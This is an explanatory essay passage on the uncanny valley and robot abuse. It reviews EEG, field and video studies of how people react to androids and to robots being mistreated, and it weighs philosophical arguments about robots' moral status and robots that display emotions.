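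Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the early difference to simple visual features such as edges and colours. They suggest that the later one may correspond to unease, but they didn't test whether people who felt more uneasy had a larger late difference. The later difference could also come from choosing a response. Humans and androids required different answers, and participants took about 800 milliseconds on average to respond to them, so at 600 milliseconds many were probably deciding which button to press or preparing to press it.

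The EEG results neither confirm nor refute the multiplication theory. A program can tell two brain responses apart even if neither involves dislike, and EEG is poorly suited to measuring activity in a particular region deep in the frontal lobes.

The ratings in the EEG study partly support Mori. Participants liked the androids less than either the robots or the humans, whereas respondents to the 2014 survey liked androids more than humanoids. The results for masks were less clear. On a seven-point scale of uncanniness, silicone masks scored 4.5 and bare faces 2.7, but Halloween masks, which are easy to tell from real faces, scored 4.3. Like the artificial humans, the supposedly uncanny figures in the second experiment were real people with an altered appearance.

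### An android in a café

In 2009, during the Ars Electronica Festival, an annual arts and technology event in Linz, Austria, researchers sat the robot Geminoid HI-1 at a table in the festival museum's café. Geminoid HI-1 is a copy of its creator, the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. It had some information about Japan beside it, and some of the time it just looked at a laptop. Unlike people in a scanner or at a computer, visitors could come across it without knowing that anyone wanted their opinion of a robot.

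Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer worked with Ishiguro and three other researchers who had worked on the android to analyse people's encounters with it. *An android in the field* (2011) gives the first results, and *The Uncanny in the Wild* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2014) gives the full analysis. Almost half of the people they observed took the android for a human being. Those who realised it was a robot mostly showed interest rather than negative emotions, and tried to find out what it could do.

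The first of these results is less impressive than it sounds, because people in cafés don't usually inspect strangers or expect somebody staring at a laptop to do much. Fitzpatrick's participants could usually tell an android from a person after half a second, but they knew that some of the pictures showed robots. The first result also means that almost half of the visitors provide no evidence about the uncanny valley, since they can't have been disturbed by the android's almost human appearance if they hadn't noticed that it wasn't human.

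Some visitors may also have expected to see the android. According to Ars Electronica's *Geminoid Research Collaboration*, the festival had announced Ishiguro and his android as a special attraction. People who go to such a festival probably like strange technology more than most, and anyone the android repelled could sit somewhere else.

Visitors interviewed at the same festival reported more unease. In *Exploring the Uncanny Valley with Geminoid HI-1 in a Real-World Application*, Becker-Asano, Ogawa and colleagues (2010) questioned 24 people who had interacted with the android. Nine reported an uncanny feeling, and seven said they had enjoyed the conversation. Five said their feelings had changed during the encounter, which a single rating of a photograph could not show. With so few people, the share of such visitors who felt uneasy could be anything from about a fifth to well over half.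 Becker-Asano controlled the android remotely during the conversations, so it is also unclear how much of the enjoyment was due to the robot.

These interviews help reconcile the café results with the surveys. Observers can see someone approach an android and wait for it to do something, but not whether that person finds it creepy. A questionnaire can pick up unease too slight to stop anyone from taking a closer look. In the 2014 survey, too, people found androids threatening and still liked them more than humanoids.

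Researchers still disagree about how much they can learn from photographs. *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley* objects that people can't interact with a robot in a picture or a video. In *Not that uncanny after all*, 19 older adults in Germany and Japan met androids in person, and the researchers did not find that the robots fell into the valley. Mori expected movement to make an almost human figure more disturbing, so live encounters should produce the clearest valleys. In the few that researchers have studied, they found a good deal of curiosity instead, though mostly among people who had chosen to be near a robot.

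## Robot abuse in public and the ethical debate

Some people attack robots they meet in public. In Philadelphia, somebody destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that relied on strangers for lifts. A drunk man assaulted a K5 security robot in a car park in Mountain View, California. People blocked and kicked Robovie, a robot used in places such as kindergartens and train stations. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) describe robots as in many ways ideal targets. They are clearly subordinate, nobody expects them to hit back, and their inability to feel pain gives the attacker an excuse.

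Such attacks are worth preventing even if nobody can wrong a robot, because repairs cost money and a fight with a heavy machine can injure the attacker or a passer-by. Engineers also have to decide what a robot should do when someone kicks it, even if they have no opinion on its moral status.

### Robots that react

Rosenthal-von der Pütten's group in Aachen first studied this problem in *How a Robot's Reaction to Abuse Influence Humans' Empathy* (2021), a report for a media psychology conference. In *Feel for me! Robot's Reactions to Abuse Influence Humans' Empathy*, Rothermel, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2023) again concluded that the robot's reaction affects how much empathy people feel for it. The Pleo studies couldn't have shown this, because the robot dinosaur always thrashed when someone hurt it.

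Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University in the Netherlands, ran experiments in which she asked people to shake a robot violently, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. The robot sometimes didn't react and sometimes made a pitiful crying sound or enlarged its eyes to look sad. People felt guiltier when it seemed upset. heise's *Study* reports that they then no longer wanted to shake it.

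In another experiment, participants could either do a boring task or put it off by shaking the robot. Most had no problem shaking a robot that showed no emotion, but once it made miserable noises they chose the boring task. This is better evidence that pity can change behaviour than the Pleo studies, where nobody had to put up with anything for the dinosaur's sake. Some people may have stopped shaking the robot because its crying was unpleasant to hear, but the guilt they reported suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

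Pity doesn't always stop people from mistreating robots. In a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give a robot electric shocks. They showed compassion for it, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In the Milgram experiment used for comparison, where the victim was a person, 40 per cent did. Unlike these participants, people who kick delivery robots are rarely following orders.

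In 2024, Heqiu Song, who works with Rosenthal-von der Pütten, studied delivery robots that answer bullying aloud. Luo, Liu and colleagues tested spoken replies in *Please Be Nice*, using a simulated interaction in which the bullying gradually got worse. They found that empathetic replies promptly reduced people's tendency to bully. But a simulation leaves out the bully's friends, and a teenager showing off to them might enjoy getting an answer.

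### Bystanders

Far more people will see someone bully a delivery robot than will do it themselves. In *Exploring Participatory Design for Delivery Robots to Prevent and Address Impediment*, Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), including Rosenthal-von der Pütten, studied the problem from the bystander's point of view. They used participatory design, in which people who will have to live with a technology help to design it, to explore how delivery robots could prevent people from obstructing them and how the robots could respond when it happens.

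Other robots may be able to get bystanders to help an abused robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Can robots keep humans from abusing other robots* describes a Yale experiment in which participants saw someone abuse a yellow Cozmo, the toy robot the Bangor students took home, while other robots looked on. Participants were more likely to step in if the onlooking robots acted sad, but they didn't report more empathy for the yellow Cozmo or think the treatment was more abusive.

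One of the researchers' explanations is that people felt empathy without realising it. Another possibility is that the sad robots made objecting seem more acceptable. If so, designers could get people to protect a robot without making them feel sorrier for it, and a researcher who measured only empathy would miss the effect.

Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University ERICA in South Korea led a study of how customers react when they see another customer mistreat a service robot. Van der Hoeven explains in *When Robots Are Mistreated* that some imitate the behaviour and come to see it as normal, while others feel empathy and treat the robot kindly. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the reaction depends largely on how humanlike the robot looks and on the observer's moral identity, or roughly how much being a good person matters to their self-image.

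### What people condemn, and why

Videos of people kicking, pushing and insulting robots have spread widely online, as *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) notes, and viewers disagree about them. In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics published a video of employees kicking its four-legged robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance. Many commenters found the kicks abusive. The company has since added a disclaimer to its videos saying that such treatment doesn't irritate or harm the robot.

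In 2019, the film-makers Corridor Digital made a parody in which people torment Atlas, a Boston Dynamics robot, until it turns on them. The robot was a computer animation based on the movements of a human in a tracksuit, so the same scenes existed with a human victim and with a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers used both versions to compare how people judge the same abuse of a human and of a robot.

They recruited 166 people online and excluded 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. That left 127 participants, of whom 59 saw the human victim and 68 saw the robot. Participants watched 14 clips of abuse in random order, followed by two in which the victim fought back, and rated each action on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

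Surprisingly, participants judged the abuse about equally wrong whether the victim was a human or a robot. The study could have missed a real difference, however, because groups of this size have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one only if it is about half a standard deviation or larger. Each person also saw only one kind of victim, so someone who called a kick "unacceptable" may have meant unacceptable by the standards of how people treat robots, and might answer differently after seeing a human kicked the same way.

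When the victims fought back, however, participants thought the robot's response more immoral than the human's, mainly because its violence struck them as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers hadn't expected this. If participants saw the robot as a victim with the same moral status as the human, they would presumably have given it the same right to defend itself. Perhaps they condemned the abuse because of what they thought of the abusers, not because they thought anyone had wronged the robot. They may also have found a machine that hits people more frightening than a person who does.

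Yang and colleagues also collected written answers, in which some viewers of the spider video dismissed the abuse because the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". When the robot was more humanlike, viewers wrote less about damage to property and more about the abuser's bad character. Their suggestions for protecting robots also changed, from property law to something like animal rights.

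Yang and colleagues also conclude that the uncanny valley strengthens people's urge to protect a robot. They base this on the finding that the two-legged robot was the eeriest of the three and provoked the most facial anger, which is weak support for the conclusion.

Viewers rated the humanoid only slightly more humanlike than the two-legged robot (2.76 against 2.52), and their eeriness ratings for the two did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The videos differed in more than which robot they showed. Viewers reported anger and guilt, but none of them had a chance to protect a robot.

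In 2021, researchers found that explicitly attributing a mind to a robot did not reduce mistreatment, though one might expect it to. Perhaps some people who bully robots prefer a target that seems aware of the abuse.

### Rosenthal-von der Pütten's statements on ethics

According to the abstract of the first Pleo paper, understanding how robots affect people emotionally is a precondition for deciding what role robots should have. In 2013, Rosenthal-von der Pütten told TechNewsWorld that if people's brains react similarly to robots and humans, "we might be either more careful in employing robots, or might exploit this". She was referring to areas where people have to deal with robots anyway, such as rehabilitation.

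Both statements concern the effects of robots on people. She does not take a position in either on whether robots have moral status or should have rights. Several philosophers have drawn their own moral conclusions from findings like hers.

### Cruelty and character

Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties to animals themselves, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has applied this argument to social robots, and it doesn't require them to feel anything. She suggests that the law might protect them in roughly the way it protects animals, partly to discourage behaviour that would be harmful elsewhere.

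The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that a lifelike robot arouses some of the same empathy as a person or an animal. Anyone who wants to abuse it has to override that feeling, and someone who does this often may become less responsive to people as well. Her account explains why torturing Pleo might be worse than smashing a printer, since few people have to suppress pity for a printer.

The Pleo studies support the first step of the argument, that people feel something for the robot. They don't show that overriding this feeling weakens it, or that the effect carries over to humans. People often keep their reactions in one setting separate from those in another. Surgeons learn not to flinch when they cut into someone, and this needn't make them callous at home. Gong's study is relevant because it found that mistreatment can spread from one customer to another, but the mistreatment that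 spread was rudeness to robots.

In 2019, Simon Coghlan and colleagues asked whether social robots could make us kinder or crueller to humans and animals. If kicking a robot is practice in cruelty, looking after one might be practice in kindness, and evidence for either effect would make the other more plausible.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a version of the argument that depends less on such evidence. According to BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, she doubts that abusing robots cultivates any of the traits that make up human excellence, and thinks we should encourage activities that let people live out good traits. On this view, there is something wrong with enjoying a robot's apparent distress even if the person never hurts anyone.

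Vallor's argument seems right about someone who tortures Pleo for fun, but it doesn't apply to every kick. The Boston Dynamics employees were testing Spot's balance, and they may not have enjoyed it or thought of it as cruelty. The argument depends on the attitude behind the act, which is difficult for a law to regulate. Many of Yang's participants also condemned the abuser's character, so the argument fits how people think about humanlike robots, but their opinions can't show whether abuse damages anyone's character.

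### Moral status from relationships

The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that moral standing should be understood through social relations, and that this leaves room for robots. They question the usual approach, which is to find out whether something has a relevant property, such as the ability to suffer, and then work out how to treat it. Their reasons are that nobody can observe another being's suffering directly, and that in everyday life people relate to a stranger as someone who matters without first establishing that he is sentient.

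Their best argument is that uncertainty about other minds may never go away. If we wait for proof of sentience before we treat anything well, we could exclude beings that deserve better, as people have often done to animals and other humans.

People's relationships with a being seem a poor guide to whether it deserves protection. Pleo gets sympathy because its makers designed it to look like a baby animal and whimper. A hen in a closed shed can suffer even if she has no relationship with anyone who cares about her. If relationships determined moral status, a toy company could give it to a product by improving the sounds it makes, and a minority could lose it because others hated them.

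Defenders of the relational view can reply that relationships are more than whatever people currently feel, and that we can criticise bad ones. They then need a standard for telling good relationships from bad. An obvious one is whether a relationship harms those involved, but to apply it to a robot we would have to know whether the robot can be harmed in the morally relevant sense, which again raises the question of whether it is sentient.

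Bartneck and Keijsers found that participants condemned abuse of the robot as strongly as abuse of the human, which suggests that they apply some of the same social rules to both. But participants were less willing to let the robot fight back. These results don't settle this dispute. A relational theorist could accept the difference, since a robot's standing needn't be the same as a person's, but would still have to explain which of the two reactions should guide us.

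### Pain on display

Others object that feelings about a robot are no evidence that it feels anything. A puppy's whimper is evidence of pain because puppies whimper more when something hurts them, and because they have nervous systems much like ours. A manufacturer can make any robot whimper with a speaker and a few lines of code. The sound would be the same whether or not the robot felt pain, so it is almost no evidence either way.

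This leaves open whether a robot could ever be sentient, but evidence for sentience would have to come from something other than a display designed to arouse pity. It also doesn't refute Misselhorn, whose argument depends on what happens to the person.

Wieringa is more worried about what companies could do with such displays. She compares them to Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which died if their owners didn't feed them. A company could sell a robot that gets hungry and charge its owner for the food. According to heise, she and her colleagues want governments to regulate whether and when a robot or chatbot may fake emotions. She opposes a complete ban because a robot that shows emotions could be useful, for example in therapy.

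Rosenthal-von der Pütten's remark about rehabilitation raises the same issue. If a robot looks disappointed when a patient skips an exercise, the patient may do more exercises and recover sooner. But the patient would be responding to a disappointment that the robot probably doesn't feel. Whether that is acceptable seems to depend on whether the patient understands this and would agree to it.

heise suggests that delivery robots could discourage attacks by whimpering, and Wieringa's experiments give some reason to think this would work. Most people would probably not object to a robot that cries out only when someone kicks it. A robot that whimpers whenever a pedestrian is slow to get out of its way would be harder to defend, because passers-by never agreed to interact with it.
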